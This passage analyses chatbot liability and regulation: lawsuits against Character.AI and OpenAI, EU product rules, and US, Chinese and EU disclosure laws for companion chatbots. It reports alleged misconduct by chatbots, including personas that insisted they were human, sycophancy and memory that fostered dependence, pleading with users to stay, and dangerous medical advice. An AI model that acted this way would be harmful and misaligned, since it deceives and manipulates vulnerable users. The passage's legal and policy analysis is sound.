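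Her complaints about the app's design included its failure to confirm users' ages, its lack of any way for them to report problems or exclude indecent content, and its characters' human mannerisms. The mannerisms are hard to classify as either design or expression because characters typed "Uhm" and stuttered to seem nervous, a design choice that reaches the user as words. The order left later courts to decide where a persona's design ends and its expression begins.

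The companies also argued that the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, barred every claim. The court agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech. But it was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The companies had compared their characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects, without explaining why words that a language model strings together express anything. The order left open whether chatbot output is protected speech, though news reports sometimes described it as a ruling that the output is not protected.

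The court based the company's duty of care on a Florida rule that someone who creates a foreseeable risk of harm and can control it must take precautions. Garcia also argued that the company had a special relationship with Sewell, but she conceded that it never had physical custody of him and cited no authority for a broader rule. So although the case is about a boy's attachment to a chatbot, the company's duty did not depend on his trust in it.

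The only claim by Sewell's mother that failed was for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida law usually requires offensive physical contact for that claim, and the alleged conduct was directed at Sewell rather than at her.

### Criticism of the order, and the settlement

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, from the free-speech group FIRE, calls the court's First Amendment analysis cursory and notes that defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal such a decision immediately. If courts decide that chatbot output is protected speech, many claims about what a persona said could fail, though claims about missing age checks might survive. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, suggests that early wins like this one may give claimants false hope.

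Another objection is to strict liability, which holds even a careful manufacturer responsible for a defective product. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the law professor John O. McGinnis argues that courts can't know enough to weigh all the consequences of this rule. It could discourage AI systems that do more good than harm, because their benefits are often less visible than the injuries.

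This is a good argument against making companies pay for every harm that follows a conversation, but a claimant still has to prove a defect. California, where most of the cases against OpenAI are, uses two tests. A design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. It is also defective if it caused the injury and the manufacturer can't show that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the second test, a provider can cite the benefits of memory, such as sparing a distressed user from having to explain everything again.

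No court will now apply such a test to Sewell's case. ABC 17 News reported that a filing of 7 January 2026 showed Garcia had reached an agreement with Character.AI, its founders and Google, who also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. The terms were not immediately available. AFP's *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* (2026) describes a settlement "in principle" that still needed the court's approval. A settlement is not an admission or a finding of fault, and the May 2025 order remains one trial court's preliminary view.

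### Raine v. OpenAI and the cases that followed

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. In their amended complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim under both strict liability and negligence that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of its dangers. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*, they allege that ChatGPT became Adam's "confidant and therapist". They also allege that OpenAI already used technology to block requests for copyrighted material and could have used it to stop dangerous conversations. If proven, this would help show that a safer design was possible.

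OpenAI denies liability and argues that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT caused his actions, according to Kang's (2025) *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide*. Particle.news' *OpenAI Disputes Liability in Teen Suicide Case* adds that the company said ChatGPT had pointed him to crisis help more than 100 times and that he had risk factors before he used it. OpenAI also invoked Section 230, a US law that protects online services from liability for content that other people provide. It is doubtful that this protection covers chatbots, because OpenAI's own model writes the replies.

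In February 2026 a California court consolidated twelve cases against OpenAI before one judge (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) lists five wrongful death claims, including the Raines', among the eight cases discussed in the lawyers' motion. The people who died were aged 16 to 48. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the judge to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026).

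The rulings so far have mostly settled where and when courts will hear the cases. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports, for example, that in April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over two deaths because the state proceedings would not resolve all of its claims. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that families were still waiting to learn whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible. The Raines' account of what ChatGPT did to their son therefore remains an allegation.

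### Memory and persona as the alleged defect

The Raines' original complaint alleged that OpenAI had designed GPT-4o to foster dependence through a persistent memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms and sycophancy. Megan Garcia (2025) similarly told a US Senate committee that the harmful features of companion chatbots included a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

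eWeek's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After Teen’s Fatal Overdose* reports another family's allegation that GPT-4o retained their teenage son's history of substance use and drew on it in later replies. He died of an overdose. If the records confirm the allegation, the provider's system held information that this particular user was in danger, and the provider will find it harder to argue that the harm was unforeseeable. Courts would still have to decide whether a company "knows" what is in a saved note that no employee has read.

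Some newer suits are about advice more than companionship. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who says that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for their daughter to reduce the medication that was keeping her alive. These claims are closer to Moffatt's, since a person acted on an allegedly wrong statement, but the consequences were far worse than overpaying for a ticket.

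### Deceptive and unfair practices

A company can deceive people through what its persona says as well as through its advertising. The court in *Garcia* accepted that Sewell's mother had alleged deception under Florida's consumer law. She alleged that many characters insisted they were real people and that Sewell believed them. She also complained about characters that claimed to be licensed therapists, but did not specifically allege that he thought they were licensed. A private claimant under this law has to connect the deception to their own loss, so the law would not help Ayrin, who knew that her ChatGPT boyfriend was not real.

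The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a national ban on deceptive and unfair practices. To prove deception, it must show a representation or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. An app that pleads with users not to leave might be unfair even if it doesn't mislead anyone into believing it is lonely.

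In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about companion chatbots. It asked how they make money from engagement, develop and approve characters, and test for harm to children. The FTC issued the orders under its power to study an industry, which it can use without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. The answers could support later enforcement, but the inquiry made no finding against any of the seven companies.

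Kentucky's attorney general sued Character.AI in January 2026, and Florida's sued OpenAI in June. On 14 October, eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that their main allegation is that the company claimed its products were safe when they were harmful. The states also cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users and built dependency. A state suing under consumer law usually doesn't have to prove that a particular user relied on a particular claim, so it avoids much of the difficulty individual claimants face.

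Italy's data protection authority, Garante privacy, ordered Replika blocked in February 2023 and fined its owner, Luka, €5 million in 2025. *AI*, the authority's announcement, gives three main grounds: at the time of the block, Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, its privacy policy was inadequate, and it did not check users' ages although it said it excluded minors. The authority found that Luka's newer age checks were still deficient, and it opened a separate inquiry into how the company trains its model. An appeal was pending in May 2025.

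Data protection law can apply to companion chatbots because they work by storing personal information. But the authority did not find that Replika made people dependent, and the fine does not go to users. Under the same European regulation, users can separately claim compensation for distress if they prove that a breach caused it.

### The European Union's new product rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It replaces a 1985 law that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive expressly covers software, whether people install it or use it online, so courts applying it need not consider whether software is a product or a service, as the court in *Garcia* had to. Chatbots already on the market stay under the old rules, though a substantial later modification can bring them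 under the new ones.

The directive covers "medically recognised" damage to psychological health. A user who developed depression because of a defective companion chatbot could claim compensation, but one who was sad for a week after an update probably could not. The directive doesn't cover purely financial loss, so the woman who missed her benefit payments would have to sue on another basis, such as negligent misstatement under her country's law.

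Several provisions suit products that keep changing. Courts deciding whether a product is defective can consider its ability to learn after release and the needs of the people it is meant for. A manufacturer can't escape liability by showing that a chatbot was safe at launch if the defect came from a later update under the manufacturer's control. This rule could cover a change like OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update.

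Courts can also make it easier for claimants to prove their case. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence and can presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the claimant shows that this is likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

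It is uncertain how far the directive covers bad advice. According to its preamble, information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader followed the advice and had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the inaccurate advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot provider could argue that a dangerous medication schedule is also inaccurate information and not a product defect. The best reply is that a newspaper prints text that a person wrote, while a chatbot's software produces the advice, so dangerous advice may be evidence that the software itself is unsafe. European courts have not yet decided between these arguments.

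### Proving that the chatbot caused the harm

In most civil cases, a claimant has to show that the defendant's wrong more likely than not caused the harm. This is difficult when the person was already unwell before using the chatbot. Research on groups of users may not settle what caused one person's harm.

Suppose that 10 in every 10,000 people in a certain situation have a serious crisis, and that using a badly designed chatbot raises this to 13. The relative risk, *R*, is 13/10 = 1.3. If the chatbot only adds cases, the probability that it caused the crisis of a given user who had one is

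(*R* − 1) / *R* = 0.3 / 1.3 ≈ 23%

Statistics alone would then not be enough to prove that the chatbot caused a particular person's harm, even though it had harmed 3 people in every 10,000. The probability that it caused that person's harm would reach 50% only if the chatbot doubled the risk. The numbers are invented, but courts have used this reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals.

Conversation records can provide evidence that statistics can't. They may show that the chatbot discouraged someone from talking to their family or urged them towards a particular act. They may also show that it repeatedly directed them to seek help, as OpenAI says ChatGPT did with Adam Raine.

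Claimants who blame a chatbot's memory must also show that the harm would not have happened without it. This is difficult because the longest randomised trials found that memory had little effect on attachment. A provider could argue that a warm, agreeable chatbot with no memory would have caused the same harm. Memory's role would be easier to prove if the chatbot had visibly used a stored fact in a harmful reply.

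### The user's own conduct

Many legal systems reduce damages when the claimant was partly at fault. If the woman lost $1,000 in benefits and a California court held her 30% responsible for not checking the deadline, she would get $700. She would get $400 if it held her 60% responsible. In most Florida negligence cases, a claimant more than half at fault gets nothing.

Her fault depends partly on what the company encouraged. The tribunal in *Moffatt* saw no reason why customers should double-check one part of Air Canada's website against another. By the same logic, a provider that advertises an assistant as a reliable way to track deadlines would have trouble blaming her for relying on it to do so.

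OpenAI's claim of misuse in *Raine* raises a similar issue, because misuse generally protects a manufacturer only if it was not reasonably foreseeable. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Since then, it could hardly claim that it did not expect such conversations, whatever its terms prohibit.

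Foreseeing a user's crisis is different from foreseeing a user's crime against someone else. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The strength of that defence will depend on what he typed to ChatGPT. If courts impose a duty to warn, providers will have a reason to read more private conversations.

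### What disclaimers can do in court

A disclaimer can make reliance less reasonable, as in the Walters case, or it can be a contract term that limits what the company has to pay. Even if the contract term fails, the warning may still make reliance less reasonable, provided that the user saw and understood it.

Garcia argued that Character.AI's small notice, which described everything its characters said as made up, was neither reasonable nor effective, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. The court did not decide whether the notice was adequate, but it noted that under Florida law a failure-to-warn claim fails if the user never read the warning or already knew the risks.

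Contract terms have other limits. Minors can usually cancel their contracts, so Garcia rejected any contract her son had made. Someone who never used the chatbot has not agreed to its terms. The heirs of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old woman whose son killed her, allege in a lawsuit that ChatGPT intensified his paranoid delusions about her (Fortune, 2025). In the EU, companies can't use contracts to exclude or limit their liability under the new directive.

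### Dividing liability between developer and provider

The Adams suit names Microsoft as well as OpenAI. When several companies contribute to a chatbot, the claimant has to connect each of them to the harm.

The court in *Garcia* treated Google as a possible component maker, like a firm that supplies brakes to a carmaker. Such a supplier is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. Even if the part was sound, the supplier can be liable if it played a substantial role in integrating the part into the finished product and that integration made the product defective.

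Merely sharing technology with the public would not have made Google liable, but Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google and that Google provided specialised computing services without which Character.AI could not have existed. She also alleged that internal research had shown Google the dangers. The court thought this could support a separate claim that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies distribute a defective product. The case settled before anyone had to prove these allegations.

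The developer of the model behind Robin, the recruitment agency's chatbot, would probably not be liable just because Robin runs on that model. The woman would have to show that the model itself was defective, perhaps because it agreed with users too readily, or that the developer had helped to build Robin. If the agency wrote the instruction to keep clients' spirits up, it would have trouble blaming the developer for Robin's tone.

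The EU directive makes recovery easier for claimants. If two companies are liable for the same damage, a person can recover the whole amount from either, and the companies then divide the cost between themselves. A user with a strong claim against an insolvent provider may recover very little unless a richer company is also liable. Character.AI, for example, filed for bankruptcy nine months after its settlements.

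### A duty of loyalty

The existing routes to liability would not cover a chatbot that used information about the woman to keep her talking late into the night without making false statements, injuring her or breaking a consumer law. Some US legal scholars would fill this gap with a duty of loyalty.

Jack Balkin of Yale Law School proposed in 2016 that the law should treat some online companies as "information fiduciaries". A fiduciary is someone, such as a doctor or lawyer, who must put another person's interests first in a relationship of trust. Balkin argued that online companies resemble these professionals because they know a great deal about their users, while users know little about the companies and have to trust them. He concluded that the companies should owe users duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, although narrower ones than a doctor's.

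Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog developed the idea for privacy law in 2021. They argued that a company should have to act in the best interests of people who expose their data and online experiences to it, to the extent of that exposure. The duty would cover how the company designs its product as well as how it handles data. Under such a rule, the woman could sue if her assistant's provider had used her job loss to sell her a high-interest loan, or had designed the assistant to plead with her when she tried to leave. She would not need to prove that the assistant was defective.

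In 2019, Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen objected to treating online companies as fiduciaries for their users. They argued that directors of Delaware companies, which include many large US companies, already owe fiduciary duties to the company and its shareholders. If a company earns money by holding people's attention, its shareholders' interests would constantly conflict with its users' interests. Doctors can have conflicts of interest too, but their profession does not depend on keeping patients ill. Khan and Pozen also worried that calling such companies fiduciaries would make them look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from changing how they earn money.

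Balkin replied that directors serve shareholders within the law. A company would have to obey a duty to users even when breaking it would be more profitable, just as it has to obey pollution limits. This answers the formal objection but not the practical one. An inspector can measure pollution against a limit, but "best interests" leaves much to the judgement of a company with money at stake. A duty of loyalty would work better with specific bans, such as one on using sensitive memories for advertising.

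The conflict would be greater for a provider that sells advertising than for one that earns its money from subscriptions. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty, so it gives users no claim of their own.

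## What disclosure can and cannot do

A duty of loyalty would limit what a provider may do with a user's trust. Lawmakers have more often chosen a lighter remedy, disclosure, which requires the provider to inform people about the chatbot but not to change it. The woman's provider could tell her that her assistant is a machine, what it remembers about her and has available now, that its model or persona has changed, or what the provider gains if she keeps coming back.

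Most disclosure rules for chatbots require providers only to tell users that the chatbot is a machine. The woman almost certainly knew that when she installed an app sold as an AI assistant. She is much less likely to have known that it was using a note that described her as worried about money, that a new model answered her on Thursday, or that the provider had tested whether asking users how they are makes them return.

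### What the laws require

| Law | Chatbots covered | First notice to an adult | Reminders to an adult | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | AI companions | At the start, but no more than once a day | Every three hours | 5 November 2025 |
| California, SB 243 | Companion chatbots | Only if a reasonable person would mistake the chatbot for a human | None | 1 January 2026 |
| China | Services offering continuing emotional interaction | Required | For users who show signs of dependence | 15 July 2026 |
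| EU, Article 50 | Any AI system meant to interact directly with people | By the first interaction, unless it is obvious | None in the law itself, but official guidance expects them for companions | 2 August 2026 |
| Washington State, HB 2225 | AI companion chatbots | At the start | Every three hours | 1 January 2027 |

The New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025) requires operators of AI companions to tell users, aloud or in writing, that they are not communicating with a human. Under the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025), an AI companion keeps information from earlier sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and sustains a dialogue about personal matters. The woman's assistant had done all of this by Thursday. But the law exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical assistance, and the provider of a general-purpose assistant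 would probably claim that exemption. Users can't sue under the law, but Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* explains that the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

In California, an adult may never see a notice that a companion chatbot isn't human. The California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025) requires one only where a reasonable person would take the chatbot for a human, and an app that openly sells AI companions could argue that no reasonable person would. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) points out that the law doesn't explain how to apply this test, and suggests that cautious companies give the notice anyway. An earlier version of the bill required reminders every three hours for everyone. According to an analysis for the California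 Legislature, amendments kept them only for users whom the operator knows to be minors. Those reminders must also suggest taking a break. Unlike New York, California lets injured users sue. They can recover their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

Washington's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (Washington State Legislature, 2026) also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to be human, including when a user asks, or otherwise contradicting the disclosure notice. Mayer Brown (2026) describes the enacted law in the same terms. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) reports that all twelve laws require providers to disclose that the chatbot is AI. Washington goes furthest on claims to be human, because its ban protects every user while several other states protect only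 minors. Its exemption for productivity tools is also narrower than New York's. A tool loses the exemption if it sustains a relationship with the user and tends to provoke emotional responses, so Washington's law might well cover the woman's assistant.

Bloomberg Law's *China Issues Draft Rules to Govern Use of Human-Like AI Systems* (2025) reported that China had proposed telling users they were dealing with AI at login, every two hours, and whenever they showed signs of over-dependence. According to Latham & Watkins' summary of Article 18 of the final rules, providers must still tell all users that they are dealing with AI, but the two-hour reminder is now about how long the user has been talking. The summary lists this reminder among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, who must also receive pop-ups saying that the content comes from AI.

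These rules require different numbers of notices for the same conversation. If someone talked to a companion chatbot for six and a half hours without a break, New York and Washington would each require three notices for an adult, at the start and after three and six hours. Washington would require seven for a known minor, because it requires hourly reminders for minors. A user in China who showed signs of dependence would see three reminders of the time spent, in addition to the notices about AI. An adult in California might see no notices at all.

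Few people talk to a chatbot for three hours at a time. In the four-week trial by Fang and colleagues, even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day, so a timer set for three hours would rarely, if ever, have gone off. The three state laws also don't define a continuing interaction, so an operator might restart the clock whenever someone closes the app. A person who talked for two hours before work and two more at night would then get no reminder.

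### Article 50 and its guidance

The EU's duty covers the woman's assistant as well as companions. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 50* page, exempts providers only where a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious that they were dealing with AI. Under guidance from the European Commission (2026), this exception applies only when almost no doubt remains. Providers can't rely on it where vulnerable members of the public, such as children, may use the chatbot and find it less obvious that it's AI. A sentence in the terms and conditions isn't enough, nor is calling the chatbot an "assistant".

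Under the guidance, one prominent notice is enough in most cases, partly because people stop noticing notices that appear too often. Providers should add periodic reminders where users may form emotional attachments, as with companion chatbots, or where a misunderstanding could have serious consequences, as with health, legal or financial advice. They must also make sure the chatbot discloses that it is an AI when someone asks.

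Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, but the guidelines on it were formally adopted slightly later. The European Commission approved their text on 20 July, to apply only after formal adoption, once translations were ready (*Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). By 5 November the Commission's web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), offered the translations and described the guidelines as adopted. Faegre Drinker (2026) mention a grace period until 2 December for systems already on the market, but it applied to marking AI-generated content, not to telling people that they are talking to AI.

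The Commission hopes that the notice will help people avoid over-reliance and calibrate their trust. It can help someone who thought a human was answering, but it does much less for a user who needs to know which answers to check, because the same notice will appear above both a recipe and an answer about employment law, however much their accuracy differs.

### Companions that claimed to be human

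In early November 2026, Phillips asked chatbots on five services whether they were human. One on Nastia, a companion app, answered "yes, I'm human" and said it was "fully flesh and blood". Another Nastia chatbot said it was not quite human and had no body. Pi, a conversational assistant, said plainly that it was an AI.

A chatbot on the companion app Nomi replied, "I definitely think I'm human." When Phillips then asked whether anyone on the platform was AI, it called itself a Nomi but claimed not to know whether it was truly an AI. The other three chatbots were playing characters. On Character.AI, a time traveller and an imitation of Oscar Wilde claimed to be human, and a time traveller on Kindroid claimed to be "mostly" human.

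These are single conversations with seven chatbots, so they show that companions still make such claims but not how often. The role-playing chatbots are also less likely to deceive anyone. Few people will believe that they are talking to Oscar Wilde, and a user who asked for a story may want the chatbot to stay in character. But a user who has begun to wonder and wants a true answer may type the same words as one who is playing along.

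A provider could deal with both cases by answering outside the story. The app might show "You are talking to an AI character" in its own plain type, then let Wilde continue. Under New York's 2025 law, an operator could show the required notice and still let the character claim to be human. Washington's law will require reasonable measures to prevent such claims from January 2027, and its text makes no exception for role-play. The New York State Senate's proposed *S. 9051--B* (2026) would forbid these claims to minors and to users whose age the operator has not checked.

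Requiring a true answer to a direct question seems to be the most useful part of these laws. It gives people the information when they want it and doesn't interrupt anyone else.

### What changes when people know it is a machine

Disclosure can matter a great deal to people who had assumed they were talking to a human. In 2019 Xueming Luo and colleagues reported a field experiment with more than 6,200 customers of a financial company, who received sales calls from either a chatbot or a human worker. A chatbot that did not identify itself as one sold as well as a proficient worker. When it did so at the start of the call, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers found the identified chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic, although the software was the same. Disclosure made them more cautious but did not help them judge whether the offer was good.

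Labels also affect how people receive emotional support. In nine studies by Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025), over 6,000 participants received replies written by AI. Participants rated the replies as more empathetic and supportive when they believed a person had written them. But people may still benefit from support that they rate lower. In a 2018 experiment by Annabell Ho, Jeffrey Hancock and Adam Miner, 98 people had typed conversations with a human partner, but some were told that the partner was a chatbot. Talking about their feelings helped participants as much when they believed they were talking to a chatbot as when they believed they were talking to a person.

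None of these experiments tested people who had deliberately chosen a chatbot for company, and none repeated the disclosure over weeks of use. The closest evidence comes from trials that were not testing disclosure. Everyone in Google DeepMind's five-day trial knew they were talking to a chatbot, and they still felt closer to it by the end.

Interviews and diaries suggest the same about people who use companions by choice. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) found dependence, attachment and sadness among people who knew they were talking to AI. One participant felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else. Emotional dependence on AI coincided with a relational harm in 25 coded passages, but this count doesn't measure what share of users become dependent.

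### Why people trust a machine anyway

A notice changes what someone believes about the chatbot, but the chatbot's behaviour still suggests a person. Yun and colleagues review research suggesting that people attribute human qualities to chatbots because of their language, displays of memory and emotional responsiveness, all of which continue after the notice disappears. The woman may read "this is an AI" at nine o'clock, and two minutes later the chatbot asks how she is coping. Like Ayrin with Leo, she can respond to it without believing that it is a person.

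Some people trust a chatbot *because* it is a machine, which won't gossip about them at work or tire of hearing about the same quarrel. A notice that they are talking to a machine would only confirm their reasons. They may have overlooked that a company keeps their conversations, and they wouldn't learn this from the notice.

It can also be sensible to trust a machine. If the assistant has given the woman forty good recipes, a reminder that software wrote them gives her no reason to doubt the next one. She lacks information about the assistant's weak points and its owner. BEUC's *Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), a report for the European consumer organisation, traces the risks of AI companions to memory, mirroring of the user's emotions, human-like design and constant availability. A user who understands that a companion is artificial can still be exposed to all of these.

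### Whether reminders can do harm

Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, argue that repeatedly reminding users they are talking to a chatbot may even hurt the people the reminders are meant to protect. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their February 2026 opinion paper.

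The researchers start from the finding that people in relationships with chatbots already know what they are talking to, so a reminder adds little information. It may add distress, because someone who feels that only the chatbot supports them is told again that this support doesn't come from a person, and may feel more alone. Reminders could also deepen attachment. If people confide in chatbots because machines don't judge them, a reminder may encourage them to confide more, and confiding tends to increase closeness. WUWM also reports the researchers' concern that these confidences lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

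The researchers' most serious warning is that reminding suicidal users that their companion is out of reach in this world could strengthen their wish to join it. Campos-Castillo says such a wish appeared in the final message of a young person who died by suicide. One case can't show that reminders cause such thoughts, and the researchers don't claim it does. They think the risk depends on the conversation and that providers should sometimes pause reminders.

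The case for reminders assumes that they interrupt the process by which users become attached, rather than teach users anything. Gothamist's *NY lawmakers add disclaimer to AI chatbots* reports that the New York lawmaker Alex Bores argued that people who know they are talking to AI still slip into treating it as a human. His argument therefore isn't rebutted by the fact that users already know, but it would be rebutted by evidence that reminders don't slow attachment or that they upset people more than they help.

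Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's argument concerns people who knowingly seek out a chatbot, so it is weaker for children and for anyone convinced by a persona that it is real. Much of the harm they fear also comes from the timing of reminders, since one that appears every three hours may interrupt someone describing the worst day of their life. A permanent label beside the text box would avoid this, and New York's law doesn't obviously rule it out, because it requires a clear and conspicuous notice but not a pop-up.

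Laestadius says that finding the best way to remind people is a critical research priority. A trial could randomly assign users of companion chatbots to see a permanent label, timed reminders, or a notice only at the start, then compare their closeness to the chatbot, distress and use after a month. Until someone runs such a trial, lawmakers have little basis for choosing reminders every two hours over every three, or for assuming that hourly reminders protect teenagers better.

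### Telling users what the chatbot remembers

A notice about memory could appear beneath Thursday's reply:

> The assistant had this note when it answered: "User has lost her job. Seems worried about money." Our software saved it on Monday. You can correct it, delete it, or ask for an answer without it.

This would help the woman check whether the assistant is using the right facts and decide whether she wants it to have them. She might keep the entry about her job loss and delete the guess about money. If the note had recorded her mistaken plan to delay claiming benefit, she could have spotted the error before it affected the advice.

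A disclosure that the model "had this note" is easy to verify because the software records which notes it gave the model. It is harder to verify that the model "used this note", since a note can be in the prompt without affecting the reply. To find out, the provider would have to generate several replies with the note and several without it and compare them, which would be too expensive to do for every message.

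Existing law doesn't require anything so specific. European data protection law obliges companies to tell people what personal data they collect and why, but a privacy notice that someone accepted months ago is usually enough.

Overload is the main danger. An assistant with a running summary may receive a page of facts with every message, and few people would read all of it under a recipe. The provider could show a small link by default and the full notice only when a note is sensitive, is a guess, or bears on money or health, but it would then be choosing what the woman notices. She might also take a short list for a complete one, or take an empty list to mean that the provider has kept nothing, even though old conversations could still be in its records.

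### Telling users that the chatbot has changed

Providers often announce new models in release notes, which describe improvements for everyone. A more useful notice would tell users what may be different for them. The details here are invented:

> On 14 March we replaced the model behind this assistant. Your notes and settings are the same. In our tests, the new model made fewer mistakes about benefits but more about medicines. It also asks fewer personal questions. You can use the old model until 14 April.

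The woman could then decide to recheck anything she relies on the assistant for, or to finish a project with the old model. The user of a companion chatbot would learn that the company had made it colder, and might not spend weeks trying to bring back its old personality by chatting. Such a notice is useful even when no model is being retired and the name in the menu stays the same.

EU consumer law comes closest to requiring disclosure. Under a 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company must clearly inform consumers when it changes a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it as promised. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must generally give reasonable advance notice and let the consumer end the contract free of charge. It is unclear whether a colder persona counts as that kind of harm, and a company would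 probably argue that it is a matter of taste.

Habituation to notices is a serious problem because providers change their chatbots so often. In a small brain-imaging study published in 2015, Bonnie Anderson and colleagues found that people's visual processing of a computer security warning dropped sharply the second time they saw it. If a provider announced every change, users would soon dismiss even the important announcements. The provider could instead run the same few hundred messages through the old and new versions, and notify users only when the replies differed by more than a published amount.

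If companies announced only changes above a certain threshold, users would take the absence of a notice as a promise that nothing had changed. That would be wrong if many small updates, each below the threshold, added up to a different character. Companies could catch this by comparing each new version with the last one they told users about. A router that switches models within a conversation needs its own label, such as "A different model answered this message".

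### Telling users what the provider gains

Most people know that companies want their money. They are less likely to know which features of a chatbot a company kept because they bring in more of it. A companion app could attach this to a check-in message:

> Our software wrote this message. We send check-ins partly because people who receive them are more likely to renew their $20 subscription. Nobody is waiting for a reply. You can turn check-ins off.

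Someone who had felt guilty about ignoring the companion could now ignore it, or decide they like the check-ins and keep them. The decision would be more concrete with advertising. If the assistant suggested a loan, the woman would want to know that the lender had paid for the suggestion and that the provider had chosen her because she had lost her job.

EU consumer law already requires companies to disclose the commercial purpose of a sales practice when it isn't apparent, so an unlabelled advertisement in a chatbot's reply would probably be illegal. The European Commission's guidance also requires AI agents, which carry out tasks such as making bookings or negotiating, to disclose whom they are acting for. Neither rule would clearly require a provider to reveal that its assistant's warmth increases subscription renewals.

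A vague version of this notice would be nearly useless. "We may benefit from your use of this service" is true of almost every company, and the woman couldn't act on it. A precise version can backfire. In experiments published in 2005, Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people estimate the value of jars of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimates were too high. When these advisers had to disclose their interest, they exaggerated more. The people they advised discounted the advice, but not enough, and ended up worse off than without the disclosure.

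A chatbot company could likewise feel freer to use check-ins aggressively once it had admitted why it sends them. Users might also take its frankness as good will and trust it more. If an assistant pleads with the woman to stay, telling her that pleading raises renewals doesn't remove the pressure on her, so the provider would have to stop the pleading.

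## Laws that restrict memory and simulated relationships

Some lawmakers have begun to ban chatbot designs that earlier laws allowed with a disclosure. New York's first AI companion law, from 2025, lets a chatbot ask users unprompted questions about their feelings as long as its operator reminds them that it isn't human. A second New York law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, bars chatbots from asking minors such questions. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a US policy group cited in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026), the 2025 law used these questions to help define an AI companion.

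The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts about 126 chatbot bills in 37 US states. The main design rules in the US and abroad differ in what they restrict, whom they protect and which chatbots they cover.

| Law | What it restricts | Whom it protects | Chatbots covered | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, S9051B | Twelve features, including simulated emotion, flattery and use of older personal information | Minors, and anyone whose age the operator hasn't checked | Almost any conversational AI, with narrow exemptions | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
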